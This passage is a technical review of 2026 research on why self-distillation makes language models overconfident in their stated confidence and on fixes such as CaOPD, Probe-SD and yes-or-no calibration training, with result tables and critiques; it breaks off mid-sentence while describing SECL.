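In *The Illusion of Certainty*, a paper from Salesforce, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that this gap in information makes self-distilled models overconfident. In their experiments, the model writes its reasoning, its answer and then a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". The distillation loss covers every token, so the student imitates the teacher's confidence line along with its reasoning.

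SDPO puts the student's own successful answers in the teacher's context. SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning) uses the same kind of loss, but the teacher's context contains an expert's solution from the training data instead.

### The argument in symbols

Let x be a question, z the privileged context, and R the correctness label (1 or 0). The chances of success without and with the context are

μ(x) = P(R = 1 | x) and μ_T(x, z) = P(R = 1 | x, z)

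This example has two questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering, the teacher reads either a helpful note or a misleading one, chosen by a coin toss. The table gives the chance of a right answer.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Student, no note | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Teacher, helpful note | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Teacher, misleading note | 0.6 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues first prove that the student cannot reproduce the teacher's confidence if the context carries any information about success. On question A, the right confidence for the teacher is 1.0 or 0.6, depending on a note that the student never sees. If g is any rule that uses only the question, the smallest possible squared error is

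min over g of E[(μ_T(x, z) − g(x))²] = E[Var(μ_T(x, z) | x)]

and the rule that achieves it is g(x) = μ(x). The student's best guess at the teacher's confidence is therefore its own success rate, 0.8 on question A and 0.2 on question B, with an error of 0.2² = 0.04 that no training can remove.

The second proposition is about entropy. If a is the answer, including its reasoning, then

E[H(a | x, z)] = H(a | x) − I(a; z | x)

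where H is the entropy and I is the amount of information the context gives about the answer. Whenever I is above zero, the teacher spreads its probability less widely than someone who has read only the question. In the example, the entropy is 0.50 without a note and 0.34 on average with one. The equation holds if the student's distribution is the average of the teacher's over the notes, as it is here by construction. A real network's answers without a note need not match that average.

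Zhang and colleagues then argue that reverse KL, the loss in both methods, pushes the student towards the teacher's sharper distribution. In the example, the teacher gives the wrong answer to question A a probability of zero after the helpful note, so the student's loss is infinite unless it does the same. After the misleading note, the teacher gives the right answer to question B a probability of zero, so the student must do that too. At the lowest loss, the student is certain of both answers and gets one of them wrong. More generally, for a choice between two tokens, the loss is lowest when the student's log-odds equal the average of the teacher's log-odds. If the teacher's 1.0 on question A were 0.99, the student's loss would be lowest at a probability of 0.92, although the teacher's average would be about 0.80.

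The third proposition brings in selection. Developers don't pick the teacher's context by tossing a coin. They give it expert solutions and successful attempts. With only the helpful notes, the teacher's chances of success are 1.0 and 0.4, which average 0.7, while the student's average is 0.5. A student that copied the teacher's confidence would be 0.2 too high. In symbols,

E[μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

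The proof adds little to its assumption that the context raises the teacher's chance of success on some questions and lowers it on none. But it does show that the optimism comes from training only on helpful contexts. In the first proposition, the teacher's confidence averages out to the student's success rate, so an information gap alone does not bias the target upward.

Two things could still prevent overconfidence. First, distillation also teaches the student to answer better, and confidences of 1.0 and 0.4 would be calibrated if the student's success rates rose to match them. Second, the teacher scores the student's own answer, so a teacher that sees the solution could give low confidence to wrong answers and high confidence to right ones. Averaged over many answers, these scores would teach the student how often it is right.

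Whether the teacher judges the answer this way depends partly on the prompt. In the SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues publish, the expert's solution ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher can copy that number. Some of the overconfidence they attribute to the information gap may come from this line.

### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B on chemistry questions with four options and on requests that require the model to choose a software tool and fill in the tool's parameters. Each cell gives accuracy, average stated confidence and the gap between them in points.

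| Model and task | Before training | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0% / 89.7% / +58.7 | 49.1% / 97.2% / +48.1 | 80.6% / 93.5% / +12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7% / 97.1% / +32.4 | 67.6% / 99.6% / +32.0 | 66.2% / 97.3% / +31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8% / 83.1% / +49.3 | 45.2% / 88.2% / +43.0 | 63.0% / 94.9% / +31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4% / 91.1% / +36.7 | 67.6% / 98.1% / +30.5 | 68.0% / 98.5% / +30.5 |

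Self-distillation raised average confidence in all eight comparisons, as the argument predicts. But accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight, although the paper's text says it grew. ECE also fell in every case, most of all for Qwen3-8B on science, where it went from 0.587 to 0.486 with SDFT and to 0.157 with SDPO. On tool use, Qwen3-8B's gap fell by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

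These models were already badly overconfident, and most remained so after self-distillation. It seems that nothing in the training pushed their confidence down, while better answers closed part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues tested the SDFT models on the task they had not trained on, the gap was larger than before training in all four cases. Accuracy rose by less than confidence for Qwen3-8B and fell for Olmo-3-7B. The gap grew by about 8 points for Olmo-3-7B on science and by less than one point in the other three cases. This gives the argument some support, but only the 8-point increase is big enough to matter.

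Discrimination rose in some cases and fell in others. Zhang and colleagues measure it with strict pairwise ranking, the chance that a random right answer has strictly higher confidence than a random wrong one. Ties count as zero rather than as half, as they do in AUROC, so a model that writes 1.0 under every answer scores 0 instead of 0.5.

On tool use, SDFT lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.396 to 0.085. The model's average confidence was 99.6%, so nearly every pair of answers must have tied, making its confidence useless for picking out errors. On the same task, SDFT raised Olmo-3-7B's score from 0.351 to 0.503. SDPO improved the score in all four cases, for example from 0.307 to 0.571 for Qwen3-8B on science. A privileged teacher can therefore leave a model with almost the same confidence in every answer, but this is not the usual result.

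Zhang and colleagues also propose a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", based on how twelve commercial and open models answered the chemistry questions. Nine of them were overconfident by 15 points or more. DeepSeek-V3.1, for instance, stated an average confidence of 100% but got 56.7% of the questions right. The other three models don't fit the proposed law. GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident, GPT-5.4 was about 7 points overconfident, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 83.8% for both confidence and accuracy. The companies don't disclose enough about how they trained the models to show whether self-distillation affected these results.

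### When the teacher stops doubting

Reasoning models state their confidence in one line at the end of a response, but they also express doubt while they work, with phrases such as "Wait" or "maybe I made a mistake". A teacher that knows the answer has little need for such phrases. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this doubt disappears when a student learns from such a teacher, and whether losing it harms the student's reasoning.

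The researchers took 100 maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved in between one-eighth and half of its attempts. The model answered them with different amounts of help. The researchers counted how often each response used any of ten words that signal doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "check". The last column is calculated from the two before it.

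| What the model saw | Share right | Tokens | Doubt words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Doubt words fell in number mostly because responses were shorter, but their rate also dropped by two thirds. The model's token probabilities also became sharper, with average entropy falling from 0.385 when it saw the question alone to 0.218 when it also saw the solution. This matches the pattern in the second proposition.

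Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers. One version learned from answers written with only the question in view, and the other from answers written with the full solution in view.

| Test | Before | Question-only answers | Solution-guided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
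| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Both training sets contained only right answers, yet training on the second more than halved the model's score on AIME 2024. The answers in the second set skip the search for a method because the model could already see the method when it wrote them. A student that copies this style commits to an approach early and has fewer chances to notice a mistake. These answers were also about a sixth as long, so the experiment can't show whether the score fell because the student expressed less doubt or because it wrote out less of its working in general.

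To test the cause more directly, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO but gave every doubt word a negative advantage, even in right answers. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. This is better evidence that the doubt words contribute to accuracy. But a word such as "wait" often introduces a recheck of a step, and a model trained to avoid the word may also skip the recheck.

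SDPO had a similar effect to fine-tuning on solution-guided answers. When Kim and colleagues used it to train the same model on about 14,000 maths problems, giving the teacher full solutions, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%. Training with GRPO instead raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. Cutting the reasoning out of the teacher's solutions made the loss smaller, but the model still did worse than before training. Updating the teacher along with the student made the loss larger, even when the teacher changed slowly. As the student becomes more confident, so does the updated teacher, which then makes the student more confident still.

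The student also diverges most from the teacher where it starts to express doubt. The average KL divergence between the two was 0.076 across all common tokens, but 0.516 for "Hmm" at the start of a sentence. The loss therefore penalizes those words most heavily. Asking the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible raised its use of doubt words from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, but this was still far below 182.5, and the student's accuracy still fell.

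Hübotter and colleagues had reported that SDPO makes answers shorter and better. Kim and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to how familiar the test questions were. The chemistry questions come in six types, all of which appear in both training and testing. In the coding experiment, the model trained and was tested on the same 131 problems. The maths training covered thousands of different problems, and the tests used new ones. On a familiar type of question, a model can go straight to the method that works, but on an unfamiliar one it has to try something, notice that it fails and change course.

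They checked this by training Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on 1 to 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training set while making responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which were not in the training data, SDPO hurt performance most when it trained on the fewest problems.

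Measurements of token entropy, which is lower when a model is more certain of its next word, only partly support this argument. Self-distillation with SDPO lowered the DeepSeek model's average entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, but Qwen3-8B's barely changed, going from 0.100 to 0.099. GRPO, by contrast, nearly tripled Qwen3-8B's entropy, making it less certain.

### What a count of "Wait" measures

If imitating a teacher that knows the answer removes doubt, training could instead push the student away from a careless teacher. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, do this without any reference answers. The model reads a problem and its own solution, then writes an instruction meant to cause a mistake, beginning "You are a student who...". A frozen copy of the model scores the student's answer twice, once with this instruction and once without. Each token gets a weight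 of

G = max(0, probability with the bad instruction − probability without it)

The loss for a token is G / (2 − p) plus a small penalty for moving away from the original model, where p is the student's probability for the token. If the bad instruction raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, G is the difference, 0.3, and training makes the token less likely. Commas and common words have about the same probability with or without the bad instruction, so the method mostly doesn't change how likely they are.

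Pei and colleagues compared this method, NSD, with OPSD, whose teacher reads a correct solution. They counted "Wait" and similar reflection words in Qwen3-4B's responses. Each cell gives the average count per response and the model's accuracy.

| Competition | Before training | OPSD | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.8 / 23.8% | 2.6 / 25.4% | 6.9 / 35.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 2.2 / 20.4% | 2.1 / 22.5% | 7.5 / 31.3% |
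| HMMT 2025 | 1.7 / 10.8% | 1.8 / 15.8% | 8.1 / 16.3% |

On average, OPSD lowered the count of reflection words from 3.6 to 2.2, and NSD raised it to 7.5. Pei and colleagues conclude that NSD prevents overconfidence. But the count is evidently only loosely related to accuracy. Almost all of OPSD's decline comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose slightly. NSD gained 12 points there with no change in the count. On HMMT, NSD used more than four times as many reflection words as OPSD and scored half a point higher.

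The link to calibration is even weaker, because a word count is not a probability. If a model writes "Wait" seven times in every response, the count is high but doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The model could still conclude after each "Wait" that its answer is right, and finish with "Confidence: 0.99". Counts also depend on response length and problem difficulty, since a hard problem gives a model more occasions to recheck its work.

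To measure discrimination, a researcher could test whether wrong answers contain more of these words than right answers of similar length and difficulty. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* made a similar comparison and found that admissions of uncertainty were often unrelated to correctness. NSD raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by an average of 7.5 points over seven maths tests, but the gain may not come from avoiding specific flaws, because replacing the bad instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage worked almost as well.

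### Replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate

The first proposition suggests a repair. If the student's best confidence is its own success rate, training can put that number where the teacher's confidence would have been. Zhang and colleagues call their version CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation). For each question, it works as follows:

1. The student answers the question eight times without any privileged context, and a checker grades the answers to get its empirical success rate.
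2. The student writes an answer for distillation, and the software replaces its stated confidence with the success rate.
3. The software makes the same replacement in the solution that the teacher reads.
4. Student and teacher both score the revised answer, and the usual reverse KL loss moves the student towards the teacher.

Suppose the student solves a problem in five of eight attempts. The example solution in the teacher's prompt then ends with "Confidence: 0.625" instead of "Confidence: 1.0". The teacher can still solve the problem, so the student learns from its reasoning as before. But the teacher now tends to repeat 0.625 at the confidence line, which makes the student more likely to write it.

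Replacing the number in the teacher's prompt matters more than replacing it in the answer. A model predicts each token from the text before it, so the replacement in the answer cannot affect the prediction of the first digit. It only ensures that the later digits are predicted from the correct earlier ones. The method therefore depends on the teacher copying the number in its prompt.

The software draws new samples throughout training, so the success rate rises as the student improves. SDPO already generates several answers per question, and CaOPD reuses them. SDFT normally generates only one, so the eight samples require extra computation. After training, the model answers once and writes its confidence, with no extra sampling.

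Zhang and colleagues tried between 1 and 32 samples. Accuracy hardly changed, but the model stayed overconfident with four or fewer samples. Using more than eight brought little further gain. With one sample, the label is always 0 or 1, so the student never learns to write a number in between. With eight, the label can take nine values but is still noisy. If the true success rate is 50%, about one label in seven will be 0.25 or lower.

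The table compares each method alone with the same method plus CaOPD. The last two columns give the Brier score with CaOPD and the Brier score the model would get if its confidence on every answer equaled its overall accuracy.

| Method, model and task | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT, Qwen3-8B, science | 49.1% → 50.0% | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
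| SDFT, Qwen3-8B, tool use | 67.6% → 70.6% | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.208 |
| SDFT, Olmo-3-7B, science | 45.2% → 44.8% | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| SDFT, Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 67.6% → 72.1% | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| SDPO, Qwen3-8B, science | 80.6% → 80.3% | 0.157 → 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| SDPO, Qwen3-8B, tool use | 66.2% → 70.9% | 0.298 → 0.133 | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| SDPO, Olmo-3-7B, science | 63.0% → 64.0% | 0.286 → 0.241 | 0.210 | 0.230 |
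| SDPO, Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 68.0% → 67.6% | 0.314 → 0.180 | 0.197 | 0.219 |

CaOPD lowered ECE in every row and never reduced accuracy by more than half a point, whereas RLCR's accuracy on science fell well below plain GRPO's in the same experiments. CaOPD also improved strict pairwise ranking in every row, raising it from 0.085 to 0.555 where SDFT had made nearly all the confidences equal. All four models beat the constant forecast with SDPO, but only one did with SDFT.

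A small average gap can hide large errors. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, Zhang and colleagues point out that CaOPD cut SDFT's gap from +32.0 points to −0.7. The ECE was still 0.228, so the model must have been far too sure of some answers and far too unsure of others, and these errors cancelled in the average.

In one example, a user asks for the text of Proverbs 18:24 from a Bible service. Both models choose the right function but add optional settings for the version and language, which the checker counts as an error. The SDFT model states a confidence of 1.00 and the CaOPD model 0.10. The low confidence is useful, but it doesn't prove that the CaOPD model spotted the mistake. All answers to a question get the same label in training, so the model may have learned only that it usually fails on such requests.

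Zhang and colleagues also trained SDFT models of six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Average confidence stayed near 100% at every size, while with CaOPD it rose and fell with accuracy. The smallest CaOPD model was right about 58% of the time, but its average confidence was roughly 30%. It therefore underestimated its accuracy by about 28 points, though Zhang and colleagues describe its confidence as an accurate reflection of its limits.

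On the task that a model had not trained on, the benefit was uneven. The table gives ECE for the SDFT versions.

| Trained on → tested on | Before training | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, tool use → science | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.358 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use → science | 0.492 | 0.574 | 0.371 |
| Qwen3-8B, science → tool use | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.307 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science → tool use | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.320 |

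Zhang and colleagues think the model learns a general skill of reading its internal uncertainty and converting it to a number. The results on science are a clear improvement over SDFT, but those on tool use are close to where the models started. After training on science, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on tool use was 95.4%, while its accuracy was 64.7%. All four CaOPD models also had Brier scores above 0.3 on the new task, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 50% confidence in every answer.

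Training on the new task restored calibration in some cases. Qwen3-8B trained with CaOPD on tool use and then on science had an ECE of 0.126 on science, compared with 0.513 for SDFT in the same order. Training with CaOPD on science alone gave a much worse ECE of 0.266, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. When Olmo-3-7B was trained on science and then on tool use, its final stated confidence on tool use was 42.7%, while its accuracy was 67.6%.

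The experiments don't include a natural comparison with running SDFT or SDPO as usual and then fine-tuning the model to state its success rate, as Jang and colleagues did with untrained models. So it is unclear how much better it is to correct the confidence during distillation than afterwards.

### Giving wrong predictions more weight

CaOPD changes the number that the student learns to write. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, keeps the training target unchanged and instead changes how much each answer counts. Before the checker grades an answer, the model reads it without the privileged context and predicts whether it will succeed, answering success, failure or unsure.

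If the prediction turns out wrong, the answer counts for more in the update:

loss = (1 + α × s) × ordinary loss

Here s is 1 when the model's prediction and the grade disagree and 0 when they agree. By default α is 1, so a wrong prediction doubles the weight, whether the model expected success or failure. The ordinary loss can come from GRPO, self-distillation or both.

The reasoning starts from the same information gap. For an answer a to a question x, with y = 1 for success and c for what the checker knows, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

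Var(y | x, a) = E[Var(y | x, a, c)] + Var(E[y | x, a, c])

with every average on the right taken over c for the given x and a. The first part is chance that remains even with the checker's information, and the second is uncertainty that this information would remove. Zhang and colleagues treat a wrong prediction as a sign of the second part. For any single answer it is a rough sign. If a model correctly judges that its answers to some kind of question have a 60% chance of success, and predicts "success" each time, it will still be wrong 40% of the time.

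No part of this loss trains the prediction directly. Doubling the weight of an unexpected failure makes the answer less likely, but it doesn't train the model to predict failure for similar answers. The predictions can improve only through the parameters that solving and predicting share.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Olmo-3-7B with SDPO, using two controls to show what the predictions contribute. One gives the extra weight to randomly chosen answers, with the same total weight per step. The other gives it to every failure, whatever the model predicted. The table shows the overconfident-failure rate (the share of predicted successes that were failures) over the last five training steps.

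| Extra weight on | Science questions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SDPO alone) | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| Random answers | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| All failures | 25.0% | 39.3% |
| Wrong predictions, α = 0.5 | 20.9% | 36.2% |
| Wrong predictions, α = 1 (default) | 23.9% | 33.6% |
| Wrong predictions, α = 2 | 24.9% | 38.2% |

On science questions, weighting all failures did nearly as well as the default method (25.0% against 23.9%), so the model's predictions added little. This is probably because the model rarely predicts failure. Over a training run, failures it had not predicted made up 34.1% of answers on these single-step tasks, while successes it had not predicted made up only 2.7%. When a model almost always predicts success, the answers it misjudges are nearly the same ones it gets wrong.

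The method looks better on tool use. Weighting all failures left the rate at 39.3%, and the default setting lowered it to 33.6%. But random weighting lowered it to 36.3%, more than half of that improvement. The method did no better than random with α = 0.5 and worse with α = 2. These differences have no clear order, so the default setting's advantage may be partly luck, even though Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs.

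The overconfident-failure rate also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that always predicts success has a rate equal to its share of wrong answers, so the rate falls as it learns to solve more problems. With SDPO alone, which gives predictions no special treatment, the rate on science questions fell from 75.3% early in training to 34.2%. Average accuracy on held-out questions was similar across versions, ranging from 63.0% to 65.8% on science and from 57.3% to 58.2% on tool use. Isolating the quality of the predictions would require comparing each rate with the share of the same training answers that were wrong.

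In a longer task, where the model acts as a personal assistant over several turns and a language model judges each step, the model more often made the opposite error, predicting failure and then succeeding. Weighting wrong predictions more heavily, at the default setting, raised prediction accuracy from 62.8% to 81.9% with self-distillation and from 83.5% to 87.8% with GRPO. The gain with self-distillation is large, but this task had no controls with random or failure-only weighting.

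These figures all describe verdicts, so they don't show whether the model's confidence is calibrated. A verdict measure can also mislead. In the GRPO runs on the assistant task, the overconfident-failure rate was lowest, at 2.5%, with α = 2, because the model had begun to predict failure almost every time.

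## Where the confidence label comes from when a model teaches itself

CaOPD takes its confidence labels from the student's own success rate, which requires a grader and several answers to every question. Developers can also derive labels from the model's internal activations, from the probability it assigns to its answer being true (P(True)), or from another model's assessment of the answer. Some of these sources work without reference answers, which many tasks lack. But a label helps only if it is roughly calibrated and the student can predict it from the question and its own reasoning, so a more accurate label can train a worse student if it is harder to predict.

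### A probe's score as the label

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models' written confidence with the output of a hidden-state probe. The probe uses the activations at the last token before the answer, when the model has finished reasoning. They fitted the probe on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using another model's right-or-wrong labels, and tested it on 1,000 new questions from each of four factual question sets. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

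| Test | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe stayed well calibrated on datasets it was not trained on, even where the model's accuracy was far lower than on TriviaQA. Its Brier score on EntityQuestions was 0.097, about half the 0.196 of a constant forecast. However, it was much better at identifying which questions the model could answer than which of several answers to one question was right. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as a majority vote.

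An ordinary user sees text and not activations, so Xi and colleagues use the probe only to prepare training data. Their method, Probe-SD (probe-guided self-distillation), has five steps:

1. The reasoning model answers each TriviaQA training question 20 times and states a confidence each time.
2. The probe scores each response from the activations just before the answer.
3. The software replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, at the end of the response and wherever the reasoning mentions a number.
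4. A second model rejects responses whose wording no longer fits the number, such as "definitely true" followed by 35. One response per question goes into the training data.
5. Fine-tuning teaches these responses to the base model, the version of the same network that has had only pretraining.

In one example, the question is which UK city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990. The model reasons hesitantly, wrongly answers York, and states a confidence of 85. The probe scores the response 0.665. The method changes only the stated confidence, so the student is trained on the same reasoning and the same wrong answer, with a confidence of 66.

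Xi and colleagues trained other students on the same kind of responses with different numbers. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B, with averages over the three new tests on the right. The constant forecast is the original model's accuracy on each test.

| Confidence label | TriviaQA: ECE | Brier | New tests: ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.184 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
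| The model's own stated number | 0.159 | 0.173 | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.446 |
| Success rate on the question | 0.093 | 0.119 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Share of samples giving the same answer | 0.063 | 0.116 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Probe score | 0.024 | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| Constant forecast | 0 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.168 |

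The second row shows that fine-tuning a model on its own responses does little for calibration unless the confidence labels change. The student trained on the probe's scores beats the constant forecast by a wide margin on TriviaQA and by a smaller one on the new tests. Training on success rates or on agreement between samples also helped on TriviaQA, but both of those students did worse than the constant forecast on the new tests.

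The question-level variant, Probe-SD-Q, labels every response to a question with the average of that question's 20 probe scores, because the differences between those scores are unreliable. This changes little on Qwen3-14B, where the individual scores were already close to the average. On Ministral-3-8B, the other model, training on individual scores lowered ECE on the new tests from 0.634 to 0.140, and training on averages lowered it to 0.089. The Ministral student trained on averages also beat the constant forecast on those tests, with a Brier score of 0.131 against about 0.15. The one trained on individual scores did not beat it, scoring 0.154.

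Adjusting the original model's stated confidence with a curve fitted on TriviaQA gave an ECE of 0.013 on TriviaQA but 0.274 on the new tests, so this simple correction didn't carry over. ConfTuner, an existing method, trains the stated confidence directly on whether each answer was right, using a version of the Brier score. Its ECE on the new tests was 0.125, slightly worse than Probe-SD's, but its AUROC of 0.815 and Brier score of 0.136 were better. Probe-SD has a clearer advantage in consistency. When a response mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, ConfTuner's final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD. Xi and colleagues ran ConfTuner only once, on one of the two models.

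### An accurate label that the student cannot learn

Success rates are the more accurate label, so it is surprising that they did so much worse than the probe. On further samples of the training questions, the success rate was closer to the model's real accuracy than the probe's score was. Xi and colleagues found the same on MMLU, where the typical error was 0.066 for success rates and 0.255 for the probe. Yet the student trained on success rates had an ECE of 0.109 on MMLU, worse than the original model's 0.085, while the student trained on probe scores had an ECE of 0.023.

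To find the cause, they separated the order of the labels from their values. One student learned from labels that ranked the responses by success rate but used the probe's less extreme values. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.096 to 0.047, but on the new tests it stayed at 0.23. Another student learned from labels with the probe's ranking and the success rates' values, and its ECE on the new tests was 0.145. The probe's ranking therefore accounts for about 70% of its advantage on new tests.

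Their explanation is that the student can learn the probe's ranking because the probe computes it from the model's own activations. Success rates also vary for reasons that the activations don't reflect, and the student can only memorise that variation question by question. As an invented example, suppose two equally common kinds of question look the same to the student, and the original model always gets the first kind right and the second kind wrong. A student trained on these success rates writes 100 or 0 at random on new questions, as with the labels of Jang and colleagues, and its ECE is 0.5. If the probe can't distinguish the two kinds either, it in effect averages their outcomes and gives both a score near 0.5. A student trained on the probe's scores then writes 50 and is calibrated.

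As this account predicts, questions that the model almost never answers correctly produce 92% of the gap in Brier score between the student trained on success-rate labels and the one trained on the probe's ranking. Noise from having only 20 samples would instead cause the most error on questions of middling difficulty.

The same weakness may explain why CaOPD's students, also trained on success rates, still did worse on new tasks than a constant confidence of 50%. But CaOPD also updates the rates during training, works through a teacher, and covers science and tool use instead of trivia, and these differences could matter. Running CaOPD with probe scores instead of success rates would test whether the label is the cause.

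Probe-SD still needs correct answers, because fitting the probe requires thousands of graded responses. The probe also requires access to the model's activations, and Xi and colleagues chose the layer it reads separately for each model. On MATH-500, a probe fitted on trivia still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were wrong, so a developer would probably need a new probe for mathematics.

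### Yes-or-no labels after reinforcement learning

A label can also be "yes" or "no", as in Kapoor and colleagues' method. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared this kind of supervised training with reinforcement learning on the same data. They trained Qwen3-4B on 35,000 examples from seven tasks, including examples in which the model judges its own right and wrong answers.

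One copy of the model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, another with GRPO, and a third with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Confidence is P(True) for open questions. For classification tasks, it is the probability of the chosen category divided by the total probability of all the categories. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

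| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO make models overconfident. Their averages don't show this directly, because ECE fell slightly after both methods, a drop they attribute to the gain in accuracy. Qwen3-4B had also been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the comparison is better evidence that more reinforcement learning fails to repair calibration than that it causes the damage.

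The TriviaQA results are more revealing. The GRPO run rewarded verdicts with 1 or 0, which favours a certain "no" when fewer than half the answers are right and a certain "yes" when more than half are. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. Each cell gives a group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| Group | Before training | Supervised | GRPO |
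|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.00 / 17% | 0.12 / 5% | 0.00 / 14% |
| 3 | 0.23 / 24% | 0.23 / 15% | 0.00 / 17% |
| 4 | 0.98 / 34% | 0.31 / 23% | 0.00 / 30% |
| 5 | 1.00 / 45% | 0.46 / 44% | 0.01 / 44% |
| 6 | 1.00 / 59% | 0.64 / 64% | 0.96 / 67% |
| 8 | 1.00 / 82% | 0.86 / 91% | 1.00 / 89% |
| 10 (highest) | 1.00 / 94% | 0.94 / 98% | 1.00 / 96% |

Before training, confidence jumped to nearly 1 in a group where only a third of the answers were right. GRPO moved the jump to the point where about half are right, which is where the reward puts it, and kept it as steep. Earlier papers on rewarding verdicts did not measure this. GRPO also raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.829 to 0.869, which shows that a verdict reward can leave the ranking intact. Supervised fine-tuning raised AUROC further, to 0.908, and made confidence climb gradually with accuracy.

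Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning to restore calibration. Their evidence is the supervised run in the table, which started from a model that had finished reinforcement learning. They call the procedure self-distillation because the model itself generates the training solutions for mathematics and trivia. Using its own solutions protects accuracy. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with GSM8K cut the model's score on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on its own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. The calibration comes from the yes-or-no marks, which still require reference answers. The model was also trained on all seven tasks used to test it.

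They then used the model's confidence to decide when it should look things up. The model first answers a TriviaQA question from memory. If its confidence is below a threshold, the system retrieves documents, the model answers again, and the system keeps the answer with the higher confidence. Retrieving documents for every question raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 19.75 points. Retrieving them for 58% of questions raised it by 18.75 points, or 95% of the full gain. Retrieving them for the same number of questions chosen at random would be expected to raise it by about 11 points.

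Better calibration mostly gave the developers more control over how often the model retrieved. The original model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised its retrieval rate only from 25% to 31%. The same change raised the fine-tuned model's rate from 2% to 84%. At similar retrieval rates, the two models gained about the same amount. The original gained 7.9 points when it retrieved for 21.5% of questions, and the fine-tuned model gained 8.3 points when it retrieved for 19.4%.

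### P(True) as a label without correct answers

All the labels that have trained well so far depend on a grader. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) replaced the grader with the model's own P(True). Their method, SECL, trains the model's stated confidence while it works through a stream of questions. It is based on the observation that P(True) is often better calibrated than the confidence a model states.

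Raw P(True) tends to be too high because models approve most answers put to them. SECL therefore also measures P(True) for rival answers, taken from the options of a multiple-choice question or written by the model. If a is the model's answer and r is a rival, the label is

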